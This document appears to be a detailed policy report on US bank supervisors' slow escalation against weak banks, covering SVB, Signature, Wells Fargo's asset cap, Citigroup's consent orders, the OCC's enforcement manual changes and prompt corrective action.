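The best-supported explanation is that supervisors felt they needed broad agreement and a very strong case. In interviews for the Federal Reserve's review, staff repeatedly described pressure to reduce the burden on banks, meet a higher burden of proof and demonstrate due process. No written policy required this. The explanation fits what supervisors did, since they abandoned one memorandum of understanding in 2021 and postponed a downgrade later that year. The Reserve Banks had formal authority over ratings, but in practice they sought agreement from staff in Washington,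 who also graded the Reserve Banks' work. Enforcement actions against large banks also needed Washington's approval.

The Federal Reserve partly blamed a change in supervisory policy after 2018, but said its effect on SVB was hard to judge. The change may have made supervisors more hesitant, but they were hesitant long before it. A 2009 review for the New York Reserve Bank, which the Federal Reserve cited in its lessons from the failure, had already found that a consensus-driven culture caused delays and that supervisors deferred too much to banks in profitable periods. In 2011, the Federal Reserve's inspector general reviewed 35 failed banks and found that many examiners had identified the main risks but had not acted in time.

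In November 2024, GAO concluded that the lack of an enforceable governance standard may also have contributed to the delay at SVB. Unlike the other two agencies, the Federal Reserve had not issued standards for corporate governance and risk management under section 39, the route to a safety-and-soundness order.

 

The missing governance standard is a less convincing explanation because supervisors did not use binding rules they already had, and they might well have left a new standard unused too. SVB had no chief risk officer for much of 2022, although the rules for large banks required one. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, a chapter of its review covering the bank and its holding company, supervisors decided not to cite the violation because SVB was looking for a replacement. The shortfalls in SVB's liquidity stress tests broke another rule,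 and the Federal Reserve concluded that they should have led to an MRIA. Federal Reserve officials also told GAO that they had not used section 39 to escalate problems.

### Whether examiners looked at the wrong risks

A competing explanation is that supervisors spent too much effort on SVB's procedures and missed its main financial risk. On this view, more forceful escalation would only have made SVB fix its procedures sooner. The table groups the Federal Reserve's list of the 31 open findings by subject.

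| Subject | Open findings | Of which MRIAs | Oldest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology, data and information security | 13 | 5 | June 2019 |
| Liquidity | 6 | 2 | November 2021 |
| Board, risk-management program and internal audit | 3 | 3 | May 2022 |
| Lending and capital planning | 3 | 0 | August 2021 |
| Vendors and other third parties | 2 | 2 | February 2021 |
| Money laundering and sanctions | 2 | 0 | June 2022 |
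| Interest-rate risk | 1 | 0 | November 2022 |
| Trust services | 1 | 0 | November 2022 |

Almost half the findings concerned technology, data or vendors, including all seven that had been open for more than two years. The only finding on interest-rate risk was less than four months old and concerned the bank's models rather than the size of its bond holdings.

Examiners had earlier chances to see the problem. SVB had breached its own limits on long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. Examiners identified deficiencies in this area in their 2020, 2021 and 2022 examinations, but until November 2022 they raised them only as written advisories or spoken comments. In the August 2022 letter, they wrote that SVB's large holdings of cash and fixed-income securities mitigated some of the risks of its rapid growth. The government was unlikely to default on the bonds, but they lost value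 every time rates rose. Two months before that letter, the Federal Reserve's surveillance staff had listed SVB among the institutions with the highest unrealized losses and put its holding company on a watch list. The Federal Reserve OIG found that the examination team did not shift its attention in response.

The Federal Reserve accepted much of this criticism. It described its program as "overly focused on oversight requirements rather than the underlying risks."

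The liquidity findings are the main counterevidence. They covered stress tests, unstable deposits and emergency funding, all of which mattered in the final two days. But even in these findings, supervisors often treated a danger as a process to improve. In one of the two liquidity MRIAs, they asked for a better project plan. They also accepted SVB's description of its stress-test shortfall as "operational."

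Both explanations therefore hold at SVB, because examiners largely missed the interest-rate risk and were slow to act on the liquidity risk they did find. The criticism about procedures is weaker for Signature. The FDIC's recommendations there were also for better tests and plans, but they addressed a weakness that contributed directly to the failure, and the FDIC left them open for years.

### Whether faster escalation could have saved either bank

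Finishing the MOU on time probably would not have saved SVB. By the end of September 2022, the bank's unrealized losses already equaled 110% of its capital. The draft MOU covered oversight by the board and management, risk management, technology, liquidity, vendors and internal audit, but had no separate item on interest-rate risk. To repair its finances, SVB would have had to sell bonds at a loss and raise capital, as it tried to do in March 2023. It might have had more success in the fall of 2022, before it lost more deposits, but the announcement could also have started the run earlier.

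Supervisors had a better opportunity in late 2021, when unrealized losses were only $1.6 billion and rates were still near zero. SVB could then have hedged its bonds or sold some at a small loss. But examiners had no formal finding on interest-rate risk to escalate. Faster action on the findings they did have would mainly have improved the bank's stress tests and its access to emergency cash. The Federal Reserve judged that better access to cash could have made the failure more orderly but would likely not have prevented it. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* also acknowledges that stricter requirements might not have prevented the failure.

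Supervisors could have used the May 2022 governance findings to recommend an enforcement action that limited SVB's risk-taking or required an independent review while the bank corrected its deeper problems. An outside reviewer might have recognized the bond losses sooner, although interest rates were already rising by then.

Faster escalation had a better chance of saving Signature. From 2019 the FDIC had relevant open findings, a lowered rating and more than three years to act. An order at that point could have required a working emergency funding plan and limited the bank's growth until it had one. GAO concluded that timelier escalation could have helped prevent both failures. Still, a better plan might not have been enough, because Signature failed two days after SVB, when depositors had fresh reason to worry about uninsured money.

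### What GAO recommended and what has changed

In March 2024, GAO recommended that the Federal Reserve make its escalation procedures clearer and more specific, with measurable criteria. The Federal Reserve agreed. On August 7, 2026, its staff told GAO that they had held training in 2025 on how to write effective findings but were still evaluating the procedures. The recommendation remained open, as did GAO's suggestion that Congress consider automatic triggers based on measures other than capital.

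GAO made five further recommendations in November 2024. The table gives the status of each; GAO's latest dated updates on them are from 2025.

| Recommendation | Agency's response | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether to issue an enforceable governance standard | Federal Reserve neither agreed nor disagreed; it was assessing options in May 2025 | Open |
| Finish the early-intervention rules that Congress required in 2010 | Federal Reserve neither agreed nor disagreed; it considers that other rules do much of the work | Open |
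| Track supervisory recommendations centrally | FDIC agreed and introduced new tracking tools | Closed |
| Consult examiners before changing their findings | FDIC generally agreed and promised new procedures by June 30, 2025 | Open |
| Consider rotating the managers assigned to large banks | FDIC disagreed | Open |

Without central tracking, the FDIC had difficulty seeing when many banks had the same weakness. In August 2025 it told GAO that it had added a tracking module for periodic examinations and a separate tool for banks under continuous examination. It expects these tools to also help it escalate unresolved recommendations.

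GAO made its recommendation on consultation because examiners at two banks complained that managers had changed the examiners' conclusions without consulting them or had been unreceptive to other views. It proposed formal "vetting" meetings, with a written record of any disagreement.

GAO was concerned that a case manager who oversees the same large bank for years may grow too close to its executives. The OCC and the Federal Reserve already require rotation. The FDIC replied that its case managers are a safeguard against undue influence by banks because they are separate from the examination team. GAO still saw a risk that banks could influence the case managers.

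Vetting meetings could also slow the FDIC down. The Federal Reserve already held such meetings, and its supervisors decided in them to postpone SVB's downgrade in 2021. A written record of dissent would show who had wanted to act sooner, but it would not make the group decide by a particular date.

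## Wells Fargo and Citigroup: orders that stayed open for years

At SVB and Signature, supervisors took too long to reach an enforcement action. But even after a bank signs an order, it may still take years to carry it out. The public orders against Wells Fargo and Citigroup, two of the largest US banks, covered management and controls across each company. The Federal Reserve's order against Wells Fargo lasted from 2018 to 2026, even though it stopped the bank from growing for most of that time. Citigroup's two orders date from October 2020 and were still in force six years later.

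### Warnings at Wells Fargo, 2010 to 2015

Wells Fargo wanted to sell every household eight financial products, a plan it called "Going for Gr-Eight." Some employees met their sales targets by opening accounts that customers had not asked for and moving customers' money into them so the accounts looked genuine. The OCC's *Lessons Learned Review of Supervision of Sales Practices at Wells Fargo* (2017), an internal review, gives the most candid account of how examiners handled the warnings.

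On January 13, 2010, examiners asked Carrie Tolstedt, who ran Wells Fargo's branch business, about 700 whistleblower complaints that employees were gaming the incentive plans. She replied that the number was high because the bank's culture encouraged valid complaints. The reviewers found no evidence that examiners then looked for the cause or asked the bank to analyze the risk. In September 2010, examiners wrote that they knew of no assessment of the risks of the eight-product goal, but they took no suitable action.

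OCC examiners issued an MRA in March 2010, but it concerned complaints in general, not sales. It required the bank to build one system for managing complaints across the company, which might have shown how common the false accounts were. The examiners did not address the MRA to the board, and they named neither the root cause nor anyone responsible for the work. They delayed their follow-up, and the due date moved into 2012. In October 2013 they closed the MRA "without being fully corrected" and moved the unfinished work into a broader MRA on regulatory risk, which gave the bank until January 2016. When the OCC completed its review in April 2017, the bank had still not corrected the original problem.

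The Treasury Department's inspector general gave a milder account of the closure in *Prior to 2015, OCC Missed Opportunities to Analyze and Address Inappropriate Sales* (2020). According to the report, the bank had completed the most significant requirements of the MRA as originally written, and examiners moved the rest because their expectations for analyzing complaints had risen since 2010. Under either account, the agency's records would have shown the finding as closed after about three and a half years, even though the weakness continued. Closure rates like those GAO calculated can therefore make banks look quicker to correct problems than they are.

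Examiners also planned tests that might have exposed the false accounts, and then cut them back. They had scheduled a 66-day review of pay for non-executives in July 2011, but replaced it with a 20-day look at how the bank's auditors covered pay. In 2013 they planned to test customer complaints and study the incentive plan. According to an internal memo that November, they could not fully assess the area, partly because they had too few staff. In January 2014, they wrote to the bank that they had found nothing in the incentive plan that would encourage aggressive selling, though they disclosed that the review was "high-level" and that they had not tested employees' allegations.

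By then the *Los Angeles Times* had published two articles about forged signatures and unauthorized accounts. Executives told examiners in January 2014 that the bank had dismissed 30 people. Examiners considered this immaterial at a company with about 200,000 employees and scheduled a review of sales practices for the following fiscal year. The OCC later alleged that the branch business had been dismissing between 1,000 and 2,000 employees a year for sales misconduct.

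The examiners gave Treasury OIG several reasons for the delay. They thought deposit accounts were low-risk because banks do not fail over them. They set their examination plans 6 to 18 months ahead and found them hard to change. They also had to staff the follow-up to two earlier consent orders, on money laundering and mortgage servicing, and canceled other examinations to do it. Following up on old orders therefore took some of the time examiners needed to find new problems.

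In 2015 the examiners finally studied sales practices directly. They issued one MRA in April and five more in June, covering the tone set by senior management, the lack of company-wide oversight of sales, complaint handling, branch testing and internal audit's failure to notice any of this. But they sent the April letter to Tolstedt, whose own business it criticized, and the June letter to the chief executive, although OCC policy required them to send both to the board or a board committee. Wells Fargo later admitted that some leaders of the branch business had impeded these examinations by playing down the sales pressure and the size of the problem.

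### The 2016 orders and the asset cap

On September 8, 2016, the OCC issued a cease-and-desist order that incorporated the five June MRAs, and fined the bank $35 million. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a separate federal agency, fined it $100 million. The bank also paid $50 million in penalties to the city and county of Los Angeles and had to repay customers. Curry (2016), then the Comptroller, told the Senate that the OCC had found "reckless" unsafe or unsound practices.

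The order came fifteen months after the June MRAs but more than six years after the January 2010 meeting, so most of the delay occurred before examiners had measured the problem. At SVB, by contrast, much of the delay occurred after supervisors had found the liquidity weaknesses.

Seventeen months later, on February 2, 2018, the Federal Reserve, which supervises the holding company, announced that Wells Fargo could not grow until it improved its governance and controls. Janet Yellen's term as chair ended the next day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fed caps growth at Wells Fargo over sham accounts, other consumer abuses* (2018). In the Federal Reserve's *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018), Yellen said the bank would not expand "until it is able to do so safely." Every director had to sign the order, and the bank agreed to replace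 four of them that year.

The Federal Reserve's *Order to Cease and Desist* (2018) capped Wells Fargo's total assets at their December 31, 2017 level, about $1.95 trillion. From the end of June 2018, the bank's average assets over the current and previous quarters could not exceed that figure without the regulators' written approval. The averaging allowed for short swings. If assets were $1.92 trillion in one quarter, the bank could hold $1.98 trillion in the next, but it would then have to return to $1.92 trillion. It could keep taking deposits and making loans throughout.

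To end the cap, Wells Fargo had to complete these steps:

1. Within 60 days, submit one plan to make the board more effective and another to improve the management of compliance and operational risk.
2. Obtain the Federal Reserve's written acceptance of both plans.
3. Adopt the plans and carry them out.
4. Have an outside expert, acceptable to the Federal Reserve, review the improvements by September 30, 2018.
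5. Satisfy the Federal Reserve with that review and receive written notice that it had met every condition.

The bank also had to commission a second outside review, after the changes had become part of its ordinary business, to test whether they worked and would last. This review was a condition for ending the rest of the order but not for lifting the cap. The cap, which was the most damaging restriction, could therefore be lifted before the bank had proved that the changes would last, which was the slowest thing to prove.

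On the order's original timetable, the first outside review would have been complete in under eight months, but the Federal Reserve (2025) did not remove the cap until June 3, 2025, seven years and four months after imposing it. It credited the bank with "substantial progress" and left the other provisions in place. The Federal Reserve (2026) announced the end of the whole order on March 5, 2026, noting that the work had "spanned nearly a decade."

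Wells Fargo estimated at the outset that the cap would reduce its 2018 profit by $300 million to $400 million. According to a news report from that week, *Fed orders Wells Fargo to halt growth over compliance issues*, this was 1.5 to 1.9 percent of the bank's 2017 profit. Over seven years, the same annual loss would total $2.1 billion to $2.8 billion. The true cost was probably higher, because a bank that cannot grow falls further behind its rivals each year. By March 2026, nine months after the cap ended, Wells Fargo (2026) reported about $2.1 trillion in assets.

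Wells Fargo has few public enforcement actions left. Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Free of Consent Orders for First Time in 15 Years* (2026) reported no outstanding consent orders after the March announcement. National Mortgage News' *Wells Fargo fully sheds Fed's massive 2018 enforcement order* reported one remaining public enforcement action, down from more than a dozen orders. Both could be right, since a formal agreement is a public enforcement action but not a consent order.

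### Citigroup: six years under the 2020 orders

In the summer of 2020, Citigroup mistakenly sent about $900 million to creditors of the cosmetics company Revlon. That October the OCC issued a consent order against Citibank, the group's national bank, and the Federal Reserve issued another. American Banker's *Citi exits 2024 enforcement action* puts the accompanying fine at $400 million.

The mistaken payment was only part of the reason. The OCC found that for several years the bank had lacked risk management, internal controls and data governance suited to its size and complexity. Data governance means knowing where a bank's information comes from and whether it is accurate. According to the trade publication Banking Dive, the OCC demanded that the bank redesign its data architecture and technology so that more transactions could run from start to finish without manual work.

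Almost four years later, on July 10, 2024, the OCC (2024) fined the bank $75 million for missing milestones and amended the 2020 order. The Federal Reserve imposed a separate fine. Bloomberg's *Citigroup Sheds a Regulatory Penalty on Risk and Compliance* (2025) put the total at almost $136 million, so the Federal Reserve's share was about $61 million. According to American Banker's *Citi freed from an 11-year-old Fed enforcement action*, the Federal Reserve also warned of further penalties if the bank materially failed to correct the violations.

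In its *Amendment to the October 7, 2020 Consent Order*, the OCC acknowledged that Citibank had taken steps to comply and met every capital and liquidity requirement. But it found the bank's progress neither sufficient nor sustainable, and it treated the continuing violation of the order as itself an unsafe or unsound practice.

The amendment tied Citibank's dividends to the repairs, but the restriction was mild for a bank that had just failed to carry out an order. Citibank had 30 days to submit a "Resource Review Plan," a procedure for checking that it was spending enough on the repairs before it paid money to its parent company. Until the OCC accepted the plan, the bank had to seek clearance for each dividend at least 30 days in advance, but it could always pay enough to cover the parent's debt payments, preferred stock dividends and other fixed obligations. The OCC also specified that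 the amendment would not by itself trigger some of the usual consequences of an order, such as advance notice of new directors and limits on severance payments to executives.

The OCC withdrew the amendment on December 18, 2025. In the termination order, it stated only that Citibank's safety and legal compliance did not require the amendment to continue, which is weaker than a finding that the bank had complied. In its list of terminations that month, the OCC (2025) said it could end an action because the bank had complied with every article, because the unmet articles were outdated or irrelevant, or because it had moved the unmet articles into a new action. It did not say which reason applied to Citibank. Citi (2025) responded that most of its programs were "at or nearly at target-state."

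The Federal Reserve had also just closed its findings on Citigroup's trading risk, according to a Reuters report summarized by Poddar (2025) in *Citigroup gets regulatory relief as Fed lifts trading risk notices*. But both 2020 orders remained in place. In October 2026, PYMNTS's *Citi Readies Audit to Seek End of Federal Oversight and Speed Growth* (2026) reported that the bank aimed to give regulators an internal audit by the first quarter of 2027, hoping they would then lift the orders.

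### What a limit on growth adds to a fine

A growth limit costs a bank more the longer its repairs take, whereas a bank that has paid a fine can't get the money back by finishing them sooner.

Citigroup's 2024 fines, spread over the 45 months since the 2020 orders, come to about $36 million for each year of delay. Wells Fargo estimated that its cap would cost it roughly ten times that in the first year. The comparison is rough because it leaves out whatever Citigroup feared from future fines, which may have been considerable, and what both banks spent on repairs.

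A growth limit also keeps the danger from increasing while the bank fixes its controls. The Federal Reserve could not be sure how long Wells Fargo would take to do this, but it could be fairly sure that the bank would stay about the same size in the meantime. Fines would not have slowed the growth of SVB, whose assets quadrupled in four years while its supervision lagged behind.

Still, Wells Fargo took more than seven years to meet the cap's conditions, and nobody can tell from one bank whether it would have taken longer without the cap. Citigroup, which had no cap, has spent six years so far on a different problem. The cap also did not prevent other misconduct. In a letter to the Federal Reserve, House Financial Services Committee Democrats listed later penalties against Wells Fargo, including a $35 million fine from the Securities and Exchange Commission for failing its investment clients.

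A cap on total assets also restricts more than the business where the misconduct happened. Wells Fargo planned to stay under its cap by reducing corporate deposits and trading assets so that it could keep growing its core businesses, though corporate depositors had nothing to do with the false accounts. A limit on new branch accounts or sales staff would have targeted the misconduct more directly, but a large company could have absorbed it more easily.

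### Why orders last so long

Citigroup had been under long-running orders before. The OCC ended a decade-old order against it in 2022, and the Federal Reserve ended an 11-year-old one in 2024. The first concerned controls against money laundering, and the second probably did too.

The orders stayed open for years partly because they were broad. A bank can stop opening false accounts in weeks, but the Federal Reserve asked Wells Fargo to change how its board, risk managers and business lines worked together throughout the company. Citigroup had to rebuild old technology while using it to move money every day.

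The procedure also adds time. A bank writes a plan, waits for the supervisor to accept it, carries it out, hires a reviewer acceptable to the supervisor, and waits for the supervisor to judge the review. If the supervisor is dissatisfied at any step, the bank has to do more work. The 2018 order set deadlines for the early documents but not for having working controls, and the Reserve Bank could extend any deadline at its sole discretion.

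Supervisors probably also have their own reasons to wait. An official who ends an order early will take the blame if the problem returns, but an order that runs two years too long does the agency little harm.

Banks also say that orders stay open because they demand a lot of paperwork that has little to do with the original defect. The 2018 order partly supports this. It followed a scandal over false accounts, but it required Wells Fargo to produce a method for forecasting operational losses under stress and a program of "key risk indicators." Citigroup's 2024 amendment required a plan for a process to check whether the bank was spending enough on complying with an earlier order. While staff write these documents, they are not replacing the systems that caused the trouble. If the supervisor will not close the order until every document is right, the bank can stay under restriction long after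 its customers are safe.

The OCC's own reviewers made a related criticism of the examiners assigned to Wells Fargo, who had concentrated on whether the bank had processes for handling complaints and paid too little attention to the complaints themselves. The OCC has since accepted much of the banks' argument. In its August 2026 enforcement manual, it tells staff not to put process above substance in an order or add requirements unrelated to the order's core purpose.

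The argument is weaker against the central requirements of both orders. The Federal Reserve found that Wells Fargo's poor risk management had kept serious problems from reaching the board, so an order that covered only the false accounts would have left the bank just as likely to miss the next scandal. Citigroup's wrong payment likewise came from systems that relied on manual work. Each requirement can fairly be judged by whether it would have helped the bank catch the original problem. At Wells Fargo, a company-wide complaint system clearly would have, while a loss-forecasting method probably would not.

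Closing orders sooner risks closing them before the bank has fixed the problem. The OCC now ends an order when the bank has met the essential requirements. According to Treasury OIG, examiners used similar reasoning when they closed the complaint MRA in October 2013. The current standard does require examiners to judge that the bank has substantively cured the deficiency, which Wells Fargo had not done, but they would have needed to test the complaints themselves to find that out.

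### Whether a supervisor could close a very large bank

The law allows regulators to put a national bank into receivership if it willfully violates a final order. This threat is hard to believe for a bank as large as Wells Fargo or Citigroup.

The legal obstacle is the requirement that a violation be "willful." A bank that spends heavily on repairs but falls behind has broken the order, though its lawyers can argue that it did not mean to. The OCC itself recorded in 2024 that Citibank was taking steps to comply.

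The practical obstacle is larger. The failures of SVB and Signature cost the FDIC's insurance fund billions of dollars, and Wells Fargo was more than nine times SVB's size when the Federal Reserve capped its assets. Closing a solvent bank that large over poor data or weak controls would very likely harm depositors and borrowers more than the weakness itself, and both the bank's managers and its supervisors know this.

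Supervisors can more credibly threaten the people who run the bank, because acting against them doesn't put deposits at risk. In January 2020 the OCC brought charges against five former senior executives of Wells Fargo and announced settlements with its former chief executive and other leaders. But the charges came more than three years after the 2016 order and concerned people who had already left, so they did little to speed up the repairs.

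A supervisor could also require the bank to shrink. In July 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren argued that Citigroup should reconsider a major acquisition because of its size and compliance record, as Law360 reported in *Citi Should Be Shrinking, Not Shopping, Sen. Warren Says*. Neither the 2018 cap nor the 2024 amendment forced a bank to shrink, but for three years the OCC had a written policy that included that possibility.

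### The 2023 policy on persistent weaknesses

The OCC added the policy as appendix C when it revised its enforcement manual in May 2023. It was mainly for the largest national banks and for others with very complex or risky operations, though the OCC could apply it to any bank. Persistent weaknesses could include any of the following:

- an overall or management rating of 3 or worse for more than three years, or three or more poor assessments of the bank's risk management over the same period;
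- failure to carry out every correction in a formal enforcement action on time;
- several enforcement actions issued or outstanding within three years.

If a bank's problems continued, returned or grew over a long period, the OCC presumed that it would take increasingly severe action, particularly where the bank had made too little progress. It could restrict the bank's growth, activities or dividends, or require it to invest in the weak area or hold more capital or cash. If those measures also failed, the OCC would consider making the bank reduce its assets, sell businesses or leave markets.

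These steps gave supervisors a range of options more severe than a fine but less severe than closing the bank. A forced sale of one business would hurt shareholders and managers, but depositors could keep their accounts and most customers would notice little. Such a threat is therefore far more credible than a threat of receivership.

The policy still left the decision to the OCC. It set no deadline for the agency to act, and the OCC could set aside the presumption if a bank promised better progress. By July 2024, for example, the OCC had found that Citibank was violating its order, which fits the second test, but it imposed only a fine and a review of dividends, with no limit on growth. The amendment does not cite the policy, so the OCC may not have been applying it formally.

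The August 2026 manual no longer contains the policy. The table compares the two versions.

| Subject | May 2023 manual | August 2026 manual |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for persistent weaknesses | Three, two of them based on a three-year period | None |
| What follows when a bank fails to carry out an order | Presumption of increasingly severe action | OCC considers whether more action is appropriate |
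| Limits on growth | Named as a response to persistent weaknesses | Still available in any cease-and-desist order |
| Shrinking, selling businesses or leaving markets | To be considered if earlier measures fail | No such step, though orders can still require asset sales and limit activities |

The OCC has therefore kept nearly all the legal powers behind the policy, including fines, action against directors and managers, and enforcement in federal court. The new manual also calls for faster escalation at large or complex banks. But under the 2023 policy, three years of poor ratings could identify a bank as a persistent problem, and examiners who wanted to wait had to overcome a presumption in favor of stronger action. Now a bank in its fourth year of failing to carry out an order has the same formal status as one in its first, and examiners have to make the case for stronger action.

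## Automatic triggers: prompt corrective action and deadlines for escalation

The presumption that the OCC dropped in 2026 made escalation more likely but did not guarantee it. In 1991 Congress had required escalation for one kind of weakness, a shortage of capital, the owners' money that absorbs a bank's losses. Under prompt corrective action, a bank whose capital falls below fixed levels faces set restrictions, and supervisors generally have to close it when its capital is almost gone. Most banks that reached those levels in the 2008 financial crisis were already too weak to recover, and supervisors have argued ever since about whether to add earlier triggers.

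### The enforcement pyramid and the value of waiting

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed that regulators begin with persuasion, move to harsher measures if a firm won't cooperate, and ease off once it does. Punishing a willing firm wastes effort and breeds resentment, but firms will take advantage of a regulator that only persuades. Ayres and Braithwaite drew the measures as a pyramid, with persuasion at the base because regulators use it most, warnings and fines above it, and the loss of the firm's license at the top. Regulators seldom need the most severe sanction as long as managers believe they would use it.

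It is hard to keep firms believing that a regulator will escalate if there is a large gap between its sanctions. Firms know that a regulator that can only send a warning letter or revoke a license will almost never revoke the license. Bank supervisors have plenty of tools in between, so their main difficulty is persuading banks that they will use the next one.

Suppose a firm saves $1 million by putting off a repair for a year, and escalation would cost it $20 million. If *p* is the chance that the regulator escalates during the year, waiting costs the firm *p* × $20 million on average. Waiting pays whenever

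*p* × $20 million < $1 million, or *p* < 5%.

At a 3% chance of escalation, waiting costs the firm an average of $600,000 and leaves it $400,000 ahead. Doubling the sanction to $40 million would lower the break-even chance to 2.5%, but if officials were half as likely to impose the larger sanction, the firm's incentive would not change. If escalation were certain, a sanction slightly above $1 million would be enough to make waiting unprofitable.

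The calculation leaves out factors such as managers' fear for their own jobs and the harm the weakness may do to the firm. It does show why certainty can substitute for severity, though the effect depends on the chance that managers perceive.

### The five capital categories

Congress enacted prompt corrective action, section 38 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act, after the savings and loan crisis, in which critics blamed regulators for acting too late. The law sorts banks into five categories. The table gives the current thresholds from *Prompt Corrective Action* (2013), the OCC's rule in the online Code of Federal Regulations. The very largest banks face an additional leverage test.

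| Category | Total capital | Tier 1 capital | Common equity tier 1 | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 8% or more | 6.5% or more | 5% or more |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 6% or more | 4.5% or more | 4% or more |
| Undercapitalized | under 8% | under 6% | under 4.5% | under 4% |
| Significantly undercapitalized | under 6% | under 4% | under 3% | under 3% |
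| Critically undercapitalized | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less, whatever the other ratios | | | |

Common equity tier 1 is mostly shareholders' money and retained profits. Tier 1 adds some kinds of preferred stock, and total capital adds items such as long-term debt that ranks behind deposits. The first three ratios divide capital by risk-weighted assets, a total in which safe assets such as government bonds count for little or nothing. The leverage ratio divides tier 1 capital by all the bank's assets, without adjusting for risk.

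A bank has to pass every test to stay in the top two categories. A bank with 12% total capital but a leverage ratio of 3.5% is undercapitalized. Under the Federal Reserve's version of the rule in the eCFR, a bank also can't count as well capitalized while an order requires it to maintain a particular level of capital.

| Category | What the law requires | What the agency may add |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | No dividend that would leave the bank undercapitalized | Downgrade by one category for unsafe conditions or practices |
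| Adequately capitalized | Same, and the bank needs FDIC permission to take deposits through brokers | Treat the bank as undercapitalized for unsafe conditions or practices |
| Undercapitalized | A plan to restore capital; limits on growth; approval for acquisitions, new branches and new businesses | Measures from the next row, if necessary |
| Significantly undercapitalized | All of the above; no bonuses or raises for senior executives without approval; at least one stronger measure, normally including a sale of shares or a merger | Dismissal of directors or executives; sale of subsidiaries; limits on activities |
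| Critically undercapitalized | Receivership or conservatorship within 90 days, unless the agency and the FDIC agree that another course is better | Further 90-day periods, within limits |

The agency must offer notice and a chance for a hearing before it downgrades a bank for reasons other than capital. Supervisors therefore have some room for judgment even under this regime, since they can act early or delay closure.

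### Small Business Bank, 2023 to 2026

Small Business Bank had one branch, in Lenexa, Kansas. According to Banking Dive, the Federal Reserve issued a cease-and-desist order against it in 2023 over its staffing, lending, capital, technology and internal controls. Examiners found more deficiencies the following year, and a second order followed in November 2024. Supervisors chose to take all of these steps, whereas the automatic restrictions began only after the bank became significantly undercapitalized, as of June 18, 2026.

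The Federal Reserve's *Prompt Corrective Action Directive Issued Upon Consent* (2026), dated June 29, closely follows the law's list. The bank had 30 days to raise enough equity to become adequately capitalized, complete a sale or merger, or find another way to restore its capital. In the meantime it could not pay dividends, and it faced limits on growth, executive pay, dealings with affiliates and the interest rates it offered depositors. It also had to report progress monthly.

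Kansas closed the bank on July 17, before the 30 days were up. The Kansas Office of the State Bank Commissioner (2026) explained that continuing operating losses had left the bank critically undercapitalized. The FDIC (2026) estimated that the failure would cost its insurance fund $5.7 million.

Banking Dive noted that the bank's common equity tier 1 ratio was about 14% in its last regular financial report, filed on April 30, more than twice the level for a well-capitalized bank. But its equity was at most about $4 million, because on March 31 it had $73 million in assets and about $69 million in deposits. A loss of roughly $2 million would have taken that equity below 3% of assets, and well under $1 million more would have taken it to 2%.

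The FDIC's estimate also suggests that the March figures were too optimistic. If the fund loses $5.7 million after the owners have lost their $4 million, the assets were worth nearly $10 million less than reported. Losses after March and the cost of closing the bank explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it.

### The record in the financial crisis

The most thorough test of the law is GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011), which covers January 2006 through September 2010. In that period, 569 banks fell into one of the three lowest categories. By the end, 270 of them had failed and 223 were still undercapitalized or on the FDIC's list of problem banks. Another 46 had disappeared at little or no cost to the insurance fund, many by merging into other banks. Only 30, about 5%, were still open and neither undercapitalized nor on the problem list.

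All 270 failures cost the insurance fund money, with a median loss of 27.7% of the bank's assets. Another 25 banks failed without ever being recorded as undercapitalized, and their median loss was 29.1%. After adjusting for the banks' financial condition, GAO estimated that going through prompt corrective action reduced losses by 1 to 3 percentage points, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

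This is weak evidence that the law made no difference. A comparison with only 25 banks could easily miss a modest benefit, and those banks were larger and may have relied more on unstable funding. The comparison also covers only failures, so it leaves out the 46 banks that disappeared at low cost and any bank that raised capital early to avoid the restrictions. FDIC officials told GAO that banks often hold extra capital to avoid them. They also said the 90-day deadline gives the FDIC and potential buyers time to study a failing bank, which brings higher bids.

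GAO's figures are much stronger evidence that the restrictions arrived late. Nearly half the banks that failed had been undercapitalized for two quarters or less, so a capital restoration plan would have been of little use to them. Of the 270 banks, 108 skipped the mildest of the three categories and entered the regime as significantly or critically undercapitalized.

The Federal Reserve and the FDIC objected that GAO had studied an unusual period, when even sound banks struggled to raise money. GAO replied that a crisis is when the law matters most. Both points are fair. A bank that falls below a threshold in a good year has better prospects than one that did so in 2009, but the insurance fund takes most of its losses in years like 2009.

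### Why capital is a late signal

A bank's capital falls when it records a loss, often long after the loan went bad. Suppose a bank has $100 million in assets and $8 million in equity, and a property developer stops paying on a $10 million loan. The bank expects the project to recover and sets aside only $1 million for losses, so its equity falls to $7 million. A year later it sells the half-finished building for $3 million. Its total loss is $7 million, which leaves $1 million in equity, about 1% of its remaining assets. The bank goes from apparently healthy to critically undercapitalized in one step, although anyone who checked its overdue loans could have seen the trouble a year earlier.

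GAO found this pattern in the crisis. In early 2006, nonperforming loans and foreclosed property made up 0.72% of assets at banks that later failed and 0.52% at comparable healthy banks. Two years later, before most of the failures, the figures were 4.54% and 1.25%. GAO also built a statistical model from capital, earnings, bad loans, liquid securities, unstable funding and the concentration of lending in a few sectors. Using data from early 2008, the model put the average chance of failing within a year at 20% for banks that later failed without triggering prompt corrective action, compared with 3% for healthy banks.

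Supervisors usually saw the trouble too. Among 252 banks that failed from 2008 through September 2010, 82.5% had been on a supervisory watch list within two years of failing, and the median time from listing to failure was 631 days. But in a sample of 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half had received no enforcement action until the last 180 days before failure. That share fell to about 22% among later failures, so supervisors acted sooner once the crisis was under way.

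Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank both failed in 2023, and neither triggered prompt corrective action before depositors ran. At the end of 2022, according to GAO, Silicon Valley Bank's parent company had a common equity tier 1 ratio of 12%, and Signature's was 10%.

### Attempts at earlier triggers

GAO has pressed for earlier triggers since 1991, when it proposed "tripwires" based on problems with a bank's assets, earnings and management as well as its capital, each with a prescribed response. Congress partly adopted the idea that year in section 39, the route to a safety-and-soundness order. The section originally called for numerical standards on asset quality and earnings, but in 1994 Congress gave the agencies wide flexibility over how and when to use it. GAO later concluded that this left supervisors with about as much discretion as they had before 1991. The FDIC used section 39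 to escalate a problem only three times between January 2018 and early 2024.

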